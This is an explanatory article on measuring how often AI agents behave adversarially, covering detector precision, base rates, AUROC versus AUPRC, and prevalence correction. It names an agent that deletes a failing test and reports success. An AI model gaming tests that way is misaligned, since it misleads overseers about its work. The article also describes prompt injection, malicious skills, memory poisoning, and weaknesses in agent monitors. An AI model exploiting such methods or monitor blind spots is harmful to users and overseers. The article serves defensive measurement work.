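# Estimating the prevalence of rare adversarial behavior among AI agents

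## What is counted: agents, behavior and denominators

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has some property during a stated period. Epidemiologists estimate it for diseases, banks for fraudulent payments, and security companies for infected computers. They face much the same difficulties: cases are rare, tests are sometimes wrong, and nobody can examine the whole population. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to ask what share of the AI agents in use act against their users, their operators or third parties.

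Published prevalence estimates range from a third of a percent to more than 25 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide by, and some comes from imperfect detectors.

### Agents, skills and transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a computer's command line) or a mail client. An agent asked about flights may open the airline's site and buy the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only answer. One example of an agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs permanently on its owner's machine. By default, it wakes every 30 minutes and works through a checklist of recurring tasks (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*).

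Owners extend such agents with skills. A skill is a folder that holds a text file of instructions and often some scripts, and owners install it by copying the folder to where the agent looks for it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has to files, passwords and networks. The paper cites one count that had reached 238,180 skills by March 2026.

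A transcript is the record of one agent run: the messages, the tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning. An agent that runs every half hour can produce 336 transcripts in a week. If one of them shows adversarial behavior, the agent counts as a case for that week, even though only 0.3% of its transcripts are affected.

### Three sources of adversarial behavior

Adversarial behavior here means action by an agent, or by a component it runs, that works against its user, its operator or third parties, whether or not a person planned it. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 fake skills that appeared within days on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. In such a case, the natural things to count are skills or their authors.

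An attacker may instead hijack an agent whose operator means no harm. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or post, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a harmless version carried out by Zenity Labs. In under a week, its researchers used posts on a public site to get more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries to send them a signal. A count of malicious operators would have missed all of these agents, because the people running them had done nothing wrong.

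A model can also behave adversarially without anyone prompting it to. For example, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test and report success, even though no attacker was involved and the operator didn't want this. To count such cases, a researcher needs both the transcripts and the operator's instructions, since the same deletion would be fine if the operator had asked for it.

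### Prevalence, incidence, counts and success rates

Incidence is the number of new cases in a period. Prevalence is the share of agents affected at any moment. When cases are rare and last a fairly constant time, prevalence is roughly the rate of new cases times their average duration. Suppose attackers hijack 100 agents a day out of a million. If operators take a day to regain control of each agent, about 100 are hijacked at any moment, or 0.01%. If they take a month, about 3,000 are, or 0.3%, even though the rate of attacks is the same.

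A raw count has no denominator. Fourteen fake skills would be alarming in a catalog of 100 but hard to notice in one of 100,000.

Success rates cause more confusion because they are percentages and so look like prevalence. The Decoder reported that the developer Lucas Valbuena ran OpenClaw through a security analysis tool, and that 91% of injection attacks succeeded when the underlying model was Gemini 3 Pro. The test measured how often attacks succeed when someone attempts them, but not how often anyone does. If one agent in 10,000 ever meets such an attack, attackers hijack fewer than 0.01% of agents, even with a 91% success rate.

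### Malicious, vulnerable, risky, over-privileged

The terms "malicious", "vulnerable", "over-privileged" and "risky" mean different things, though writers on agent security often use them interchangeably. A malicious skill has an author who means harm, while a vulnerable one has a flaw that somebody else could exploit. An over-privileged skill can access more than its job requires. A risky skill could do serious damage if something went wrong, whoever was at fault.

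Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each listing, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Each listing got one score for signs of malicious intent and a separate score for exposure, meaning how much its capabilities could put at risk.

Seven listings in ten (4,431) had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading passwords. About half (3,089, or 49%) counted as risky, but only 338, or 5.4%, crossed the threshold for "suspicious" or "malicious". All 338 had at least medium exposure, yet at the two highest exposure levels, benign listings outnumbered flagged ones by 1,306 to 315. The choice of property can also change which marketplace looks more dangerous. ClawHub had a larger share of risky listings than its rival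 skillsmp (65.6% against 39.0%), but a smaller share with any sign of a threat (3.6% against 6.6%).

The 5.4% could be too high or too low. About a third of the listings with a threat signal were offensive security tools published openly as skills, which a professional tester might install on purpose. Human review of the flagged listings was still under way, so the study has no figure for how many of the flags were right. Metano Labs, which built the scanner, employs three of the study's five authors. The study sampled listings by popularity band, so the shares do not describe either marketplace as a whole. To check for missed threats, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found none, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A rate of 2.1% across the 5,971 benign listings would be 125 skills, more than a third of the number flagged.

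### The two-by-two table

A detector is any procedure that flags cases as adversarial, whether a keyword filter or a language model with a list of criteria; one that checks skills or files is a scanner. Three quantities describe its errors:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly adversarial cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Specificity is one minus this rate.
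- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly adversarial.

To estimate any of them, a researcher has to know the truth about at least some cases. Researchers get this from a reference standard, which is a slower and more trusted judgment, usually human review.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 agents are adversarial, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

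| | Adversarial | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity (90 out of 100) and the false-positive rate (9,999 out of 999,900) come from the columns. Precision comes from the top row and is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so nearly all the alerts are false. True prevalence in this population is 0.01%, but the detector flags 1.01%, so a researcher who publishes the flagged share as the prevalence overstates it about a hundredfold.

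### Moltbook: posts, agents and what agents read

Moltbook is a discussion site, modeled on Reddit, whose members are meant to be AI agents. It opened on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10. Anyone could download the posts, so within weeks researchers had a large population of agents to study, but they measured it in several incompatible ways.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied nearly the same categories to posts and comments combined, using a classifier that compares each text with examples labeled by people. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked for "action-inducing" posts, which contain commands or other language urging the reader to do something. Two other papers give a figure for prompt injection. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection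 in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) searched for keywords, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) used 11 text patterns.

| Source | What it flagged | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10a Labs | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 228,684 posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | Malicious posts only | 228,684 posts | 1.48% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Toxic, manipulative or malicious items | 2,494,810 posts and comments | 27.6% |
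| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Malicious items only | 2,494,810 posts and comments | 7.2% |
| Manik and Wang | Action-inducing posts | 39,026 posts | 18.4% |
| Keane | Prompt injection | 137,014 posts and comments | 10.07% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Prompt injection | 2,615,098 posts | 0.35% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Agents with at least one such post | 175,886 posting agents | 1.0% |

The two figures near 18% match by coincidence, because they measure different behavior. A helpful installation guide can be action-inducing, and a manipulative sermon may contain no commands. Most of the 18.28% is manipulative rhetoric, the category where the human reviewers at 10a Labs most often disagreed with the model. For malicious content, which the two studies define almost identically, Zerhoudi and colleagues still found about five times the share that 10a Labs did. They included comments, covered more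 weeks and used a different classifier, and any of these could explain the gap.

Keane's headline rate of 10.07% is almost thirty times the 0.35% reported by Gautam and colleagues, though both call what they count prompt injection. Keane's definition is wide and includes embedded marketing and promotional material, which made up 16.7% of the injections in a first sample of 47,735 items. Keane gives the injection rate in that sample as 18.85% and attributes the later fall to 10.07% to one hyperactive agent, which wrote 1,137 of the sample's 4,209 injections. But 4,209 out of 47,735 is 8.8%, so by these counts the rate rose slightly. The agent's share of the larger collection, given as 3.1%, is also inconsistent with the counts. That share of 13,799 injections is about 430, fewer than the agent had already written in the first sample, which the larger collection extends. The 10.07% does agree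 with its own counts, and is the only one of Keane's two rates worth using. Gautam and colleagues state that nobody has formally evaluated the precision or recall of the patterns behind their 0.35%.

Their archive is still the best illustration of how the choice of unit changes the estimate, because the labels stay the same while the denominator changes. The share is 0.35% of posts but about 1% of agents, since one flagged post in 78 days is enough to flag an agent and the average agent posted 15 times. The same 1,746 agents make up 0.12% of the 1.5 million accounts registered by February. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people owned those accounts. A regulator concerned with operators would want the share of those people who own flagged agents, which could be higher or lower than any of these figures, depending on how many people own the 1,746 agents.

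A percentage of posts mostly reflects what the busiest accounts do. The top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of all posts, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), while 28.7% of agents posted only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced 20.5% of the harmful items to 10 of 30,528 authors. Counting accounts instead of posts can also change which behavior ranks higher. The largest group of malicious posts that 10a Labs found was a trading scam, with about 207 posts from two accounts, while links to cryptocurrency scams made up about 112 posts from 112 accounts.

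None of these figures separates adversarial behavior by source. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and people could also post directly through agent accounts. A hostile post may therefore come from a person, an agent following its owner's orders, a hijacked agent or a model acting alone, and the text looks the same in each case.

Prevalence can also be measured as a share of the posts that agents read. The 10a Labs press release switched to this unit without noting the change, describing the 18% as a share of "posts agents encountered during normal platform use", although the study had counted published posts. Estimating the share encountered requires weighting each post by the number of agents that read it, and those numbers are far from equal. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) found that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement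 of normal ones. If readership followed the same ratio, the 1.48% of posts that are malicious would make up 8.3% of what agents read. Floods have the opposite effect, because every post in a flood counts as published, but an agent that fetches a page of the feed sees only as many as fit on it. On January 31, two accounts, probably under one operator, published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The public data are not enough to determine which effect is larger, because the archive has scores and comment counts for each post but no record of views.

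## Why most alerts are false when the behavior is rare

Nearly all the alerts in the two-by-two table are false because harmless agents outnumber adversarial ones by 9,999 to 1. Wrongly flagging even 1% of the harmless agents produces far more alerts than the adversarial agents can.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in. Here the hypothesis is that an agent is adversarial, and the evidence is an alert. An alert can come about in two ways. Either the agent is adversarial and the detector catches it, which has a probability of prevalence × sensitivity, or the agent is harmless and the detector makes a mistake, which has a probability of (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Precision is the probability of a correct alert divided by the probability of any alert:

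precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

For each of the million agents, the probability of a correct alert is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and the probability of a false alert is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. These sum to 0.010089, so about 0.9% of alerts are correct (0.00009 / 0.010089).

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds. An alert multiplies the odds that an agent is adversarial by sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 for this detector. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alert and are 1 to 111 after it. So the alert carries a lot of information, but the agent is still very probably harmless. The same detector looks excellent in a population where adversarial agents are common:

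| Prevalence | False alerts per true alert | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 111 | 0.9% |

To reach 50% precision, the detector can raise no more false alerts than true ones. With 90 true alerts, it can raise at most 90 false ones among the 999,900 harmless agents, so its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, a factor of 111. Improving sensitivity helps little. If the detector caught all 100 adversarial agents and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

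It is also hard to show that a detector has such a low false-positive rate. Even if the detector raises no false alerts in testing, a tester must run it on about 33,000 harmless cases to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009%.

A false-positive rate per transcript can't be used as a rate per agent. Suppose an agent runs every half hour, producing 336 transcripts a week, and a detector checks them all, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless transcripts. If its mistakes are independent, a harmless agent has a 3.4% chance (0.99 to the power of 336) of avoiding a false alert that week, so the detector would flag about 97% of harmless agents. The true figure would be lower because real mistakes tend to repeat. An agent that works through the same checklist every time will often trigger the same error or none.

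### Intruders and spies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson's example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of a break-in. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two in three alarms are real. If it catches 70% of them, which is more realistic, that share falls only to 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches all 20.

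Axelsson then compared published test results with the requirement of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting the requirement. Nobody had studied how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

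Axelsson acknowledges that the numbers for the installation were assumptions, because reliable figures on break-ins were hard to get. He nevertheless expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more log data and break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly. The same could happen with AI agents. If harmless runs increase faster than adversarial ones, precision falls even if the detector is as good as before.

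Three years later, the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a similar case for security screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It supposes that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and that all 10,000 take a lie-detector test, one more accurate than any real polygraph is likely to be. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to look before an employee fails:

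| Threshold | Spies who fail | Non-spies who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| High enough to spare most loyal staff | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the higher threshold, the test classifies about 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be correct for about 99.9% of them, so overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when the behavior is rare.

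If the examiners instead give the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false positives per true positive far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. Its exact numbers come from a simple statistical model, which it warned against taking literally, but it expected any plausible model to give the same orders of magnitude. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to screen employees, and that a failed test should at most lead to further investigation.

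### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The council gives its hypothetical polygraph an "accuracy index" of 0.90. Machine learning researchers call this measure the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and many papers on AI detectors report it as their main result.

Most detectors give each case a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a case triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial cases but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

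The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on prevalence, because sensitivity is measured only on adversarial cases and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 keeps that score whether half the agents are adversarial or one in 10,000. Most of the area also comes from thresholds that produce too many false positives to be useful for finding rare cases. When one in 10,000 agents is adversarial, precision reaches 50% only at false-positive rates below about 0.01%, the leftmost ten-thousandth of the plot's width.

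A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends it for data in which one class is much rarer, because people looking at a ROC plot tend to misread what its specificity means for reliability. Unlike the area under a ROC curve, the area under a precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on prevalence. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so a score of 0.3 is poor if half the cases are adversarial and impressive if 1% are. Two detectors' AUPRCs therefore can't be compared directly if their test sets contain different shares of attacks.

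Two 2024 papers dispute many researchers' conclusion that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever one class is rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) argues that this conclusion misinterprets the difference between the two curves. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies 424 papers that make the claim, 167 of them without citing a source, and tries to refute it mathematically.

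McDermott and colleagues consider a ranking in which a harmless case sits just above an adversarial one. Swapping the two corrects one mistake and raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. The right measure therefore depends on how people will use the ranking rather than on how rare the cases are. If reviewers will read only the highest-scoring transcripts, mistakes at the top matter most, so AUPRC is the better choice. In early cancer screening, where missing a case is very harmful, the threshold will be low, so mistakes near the top don't affect which cases are missed. For that use, they recommend AUROC.

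AUPRC can also favor groups in which the behavior is already common. In a simulation with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence, choosing improvements by AUPRC mostly helped the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. A company that chose a skill scanner by AUPRC could get one that works better on a marketplace where malicious skills are more common than on one where they are rarer.

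This dispute is about how to compare detectors and doesn't affect the formula for precision. Someone estimating prevalence can largely ignore it, since neither area measures how often the detector errs at the threshold in use. The researcher needs the sensitivity and the false-positive rate at that threshold.

### Eleven evaluations and a test at 2%

Evaluations of detectors for AI agents rarely use realistic shares of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or malfunctioning agents in records of their runs. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Six did not test on data from a second source. The eleven came from targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so the searches may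 have missed better evaluations.

The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. Their main data came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They trained simple detectors on it, set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and calculated what precision would be if 2% of runs were successful hijacks. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck needs no training on the benchmark and has its own rule for raising an alert.

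| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on tools and behavior | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-based classifier on the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
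| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the logistic regression produces about 12 false alerts for every true one at a prevalence of 2%, which is a generous assumption. At the 0.01% prevalence of the earlier example, only about one alert in 2,500 would be true.

The word-based classifier appears to solve the problem mostly because it learned how the data were made. Each type of run in AgentDrift has its own template, and even a trivial token like "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs and under 5% of the attacked ones. The classifier's perfect precision was also measured on only 825 harmless test cases. Zero false alerts in that sample is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, which would put precision below 2% at 0.01% prevalence.

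The detectors trained on AgentDrift all did about as well as guessing when run on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, and the logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained within AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. However, the word-based classifier could also rely on wording there, since nearly all the attacks contained one of five fixed phrases.

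New tools can raise a detector's false-positive rate even within one benchmark. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools the detectors had seen in training, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's rose from 4.5% to 74%. A version of the neural network trained with some names hidden at random stayed at 7% or below. A detector's published false-positive rate may therefore be far from its rate on a company's own agents, which will often use tools that no benchmark includes.

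AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, where it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, far above every detector trained on AgentDrift. With Llama, it flagged 17.3% of the harmless runs, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 3.8%, which gives a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is based on about 15 false alerts among 392 harmless runs, and the 95% interval for precision is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude had the worst precision in the table.

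AlignmentCheck's results may slightly overstate its performance, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and a Llama 3.3 model generated AgentDrift. The transfer test covered one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and a single model produced 81% of the hijacked runs in AgentDojo. The attacks did not adapt to the detectors, as real attacks might. The 2% rate is also hypothetical. Abbasi and colleagues chose a range of 1% to 10% and had too few cases to go much lower. The study is good evidence that a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts, but a company can't use it to determine what share of its own alerts will be false.

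### Hard negatives

The formula for precision uses a single false-positive rate for all harmless cases, but some are much easier to mistake for attacks than others. Researchers call harmless cases that resemble the target behavior hard negatives. For a detector of data theft, one example is an agent emailing a contract to an outside lawyer at its owner's request.

In the AgentDrift test, the logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the plain harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test cases, so the overall false positive rate was 19.2%. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 7.6%, but it would have been 11.7% with only plain runs as the harmless cases and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases used in the test.

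Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, describes a worse case, in which all 2,520 runs in the original test set were attacks and none were ordinary use. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store a malicious instruction, and the agent retrieves and follows it in a later session, for example by emailing documents to the attacker. Leong built a detector that looks only at the sequence of tool calls. It separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the usual cross-validation and 0.907 with a stricter split. The 601 negatives were sessions in which the agent had not sent the information out, often because a defense had intervened.

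Leong then ran the detector on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which the agent had to email a status update to its team. It flagged 1,713 of them (41.2%), exactly those in which the agent had looked something up in its memory before sending the email. A successful attack has to include that sequence, but an assistant also follows it when it checks its memory for a deadline before writing to a colleague. The first test could not show this problem because its negatives were blocked attacks, which often ended before the email.

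The 41.2% depends on how Leong set up the sessions. The detector flagged 57.6% of sessions when the instructions required the agent to check its memory and 24.7% when checking was optional. Some models almost always looked things up first and set off the detector in 76% to 100% of sessions, while others never did. A company that switched to a model that looks things up more often could see its alerts multiply with no increase in attacks. If 1% of sessions were under attack, only about one alert in 26 would be correct even at the lowest pooled rate, 24.7%.

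One fix is to raise an alert only if the email also goes to someone outside the organization. This combined rule raised no false alerts on the first set of harmless sessions, but only because every email in them went to a colleague. When Leong gave agents legitimate reasons to write to clients, vendors and auditors, the rule flagged 58 of 129 emails.

### When low precision is acceptable

A detector with low precision can still be useful. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert in the example of a million agents. Reviewing all 10,089 alerts takes about 840 hours and finds 90 adversarial agents, or a little over nine hours for each one found. Reviewing agents at random would take more than 830 hours for each. If an undetected agent could empty a company's accounts, it is worth spending nine hours to find one. Automatically suspending every flagged agent would be harder to justify,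 since it would shut down 9,999 harmless agents to stop 90.

Medicine often works this way, with a cheap test for many people and a better one for those who test positive. A second check can greatly improve precision if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running such a detector, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, on the 10,089 alerts would leave about 81 true and 100 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but nine more adversarial agents would be missed. Two detectors that flag the same hard negatives gain much less, as Leong's combined rule did. There may also be no better test to use as a follow-up. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph had no such test, which left only a full investigation of everyone who failed.

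Ranking the alerts also helps. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, so precision matters most near the top of the list. At a 2% attack rate, the neural network in the AgentDrift test had a precision of 38% averaged over all levels of sensitivity, compared with 24% at its fixed threshold. A defender can also respond in stages. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alert costs too much and that ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless, and proposes rules for waiting before acting on a signal.

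These replies depend on someone doing the review. Axelsson worried that a security officer who mostly sees false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one. Leong recommended the memory-poisoning detector as a first filter, arguing that it would cut later inspections by 42% to 75%, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. Inspecting fewer cases costs less than inspecting everything, whether or not the remaining alerts are worth acting on.

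Estimating prevalence from a review queue also requires a separate estimate of the detector's sensitivity, to correct for the adversarial agents it missed. Reviewers can remove the false alerts, but they never see those agents.

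## From an alert count to a prevalence estimate

A researcher who knows a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates can calculate the prevalence from the flagged share. When the behavior is rare, though, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how precisely the researcher knows the false-positive rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the overall probability of an alert, which is the denominator in the formula for precision:

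flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If no agent were adversarial, the flagged share would equal the false-positive rate. Each adversarial agent that takes the place of a harmless one raises the expected number of alerts by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

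For the 10,089 alerts in the example of a million agents, the correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 100 agents, which is the true number.

The flagged share can overstate or understate prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out where the bias changes direction. For this detector, the flagged share is too high when true prevalence is below about 9.1% and too low above that, because missed cases then outnumber false alerts.

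If the detector flags adversarial and harmless agents at the same rate, the formula's denominator is zero and no correction can recover prevalence from that detector. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues moved from one benchmark to another came close to flagging both at the same rate.

Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the variance. Let p be the flagged share, n the number of agents scanned, π the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Suppose a researcher measured s on m₁ adversarial cases and f on m₀ harmless ones. Then:

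variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

The first term is chance variation in the number of alerts, the second is uncertainty about sensitivity, and the third is uncertainty about the false-positive rate. When the behavior is rare, the factor π² makes the second term tiny, but (1 − π)² is close to 1 and barely reduces the third.

Edwards and colleagues apply the formulas to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

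### A false-positive rate off by 0.02 points

The correction returned 100 agents because the assumed false-positive rate of 1% was exactly right. Suppose the researcher still assumes 1%, but the true rate is slightly different. The population has 100 adversarial agents in every row of this table:

| True false-positive rate | Agents flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98% | 9,889 | −125 |
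| 0.99% | 9,989 | −12 |
| 1.00% | 10,089 | 100 |
| 1.01% | 10,189 | 212 |
| 1.02% | 10,289 | 325 |
| 1.10% | 11,089 | 1,223 |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the false positive rate can more than triple the estimate or make it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the detector caught 80% of adversarial agents but the researcher assumed it caught 90%, the researcher would estimate 89 adversarial agents instead of the true 100.

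Measuring a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 950,000 verified harmless cases. Anyone able to verify that many agents could count the adversarial ones directly. Even with 950,000 cases, the margin of error would be about 225 agents. Getting it below 100 would take about 4.8 million cases, several times the size of the population.

The number of false alerts varies by chance from one scan to the next, so the estimate would be uncertain even if the detector's long-run false-positive rate were known exactly. In a scan of a million agents, this variation alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 220 agents.

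Adversarial agents raise the flagged share by prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate), which here is only 0.0089 percentage points. If the researcher's uncertainty about the false-positive rate is larger than that, they can't distinguish this increase from an error in their estimate of the false-positive rate, and scanning more agents with the same detector won't help.

A stricter threshold sometimes reduces the number of verified harmless cases needed. Suppose that at such a threshold the detector catches only 45% of adversarial agents but wrongly flags just 0.01% of harmless ones. Getting the margin of error below 100 agents would then take about 190,000 verified harmless cases rather than 4.8 million. A security team might not accept missing more than half the adversarial agents, but someone estimating prevalence can correct for the missed agents if the detector's sensitivity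 is known.

The flagged share also sets an upper limit on prevalence that doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. If all 10,089 alerts were correct and the sensitivity were 90%, there would be about 11,200 adversarial agents, or 1.1%. So the detector can rule out a prevalence of 5%, although it can't distinguish 0.01% from zero.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does. Such a zero isn't evidence that the behavior is absent. Replacing negative estimates also biases averages upward, because it raises estimates that are too low without lowering any that are too high. Reporting the negative estimate is more informative, since it may be due to chance or may mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for this population.

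### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A Stanford-led team faced this problem in April 2020, when it tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, a sign of past infection. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported that 50 people (1.5%) tested positive.

The team had recruited participants through Facebook ads and got too many women and too few Hispanic and Asian residents. Weighting the sample to match the county by zip code, sex and race raised the positive share to 2.8%. The team then corrected for test errors, which gave 2.5% to 4.2%, depending on the validation data. This implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the confirmed number. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, well below most estimates at the time.

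The team estimated the false positive rate from 401 blood samples without antibodies, 371 from the manufacturer and 30 from Stanford. The test wrongly flagged two of them, a rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 17 false positives in the survey. But two errors in 401 samples are also compatible with a rate as high as 1.7%. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that a rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 false positives. He thought the data could not rule out that nobody in the county had been infected, though he didn't believe this was the case.

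The preprint did warn that if the false-positive rate was above 2.1%, the estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero. That limit is higher than Gelman's 1.5% because the team subtracted false positives from the weighted share of 2.8%, not the raw 1.5%. The weights were a weak basis for this, since the team had spread 50 positive tests over 58 zip codes. The intervals were also too narrow. The geneticist Jeffrey Spence told The Stanford Daily that the team seemed to have divided the variance by the sample size one time too many, and the statistician Will Fithian agreed that this was an error.

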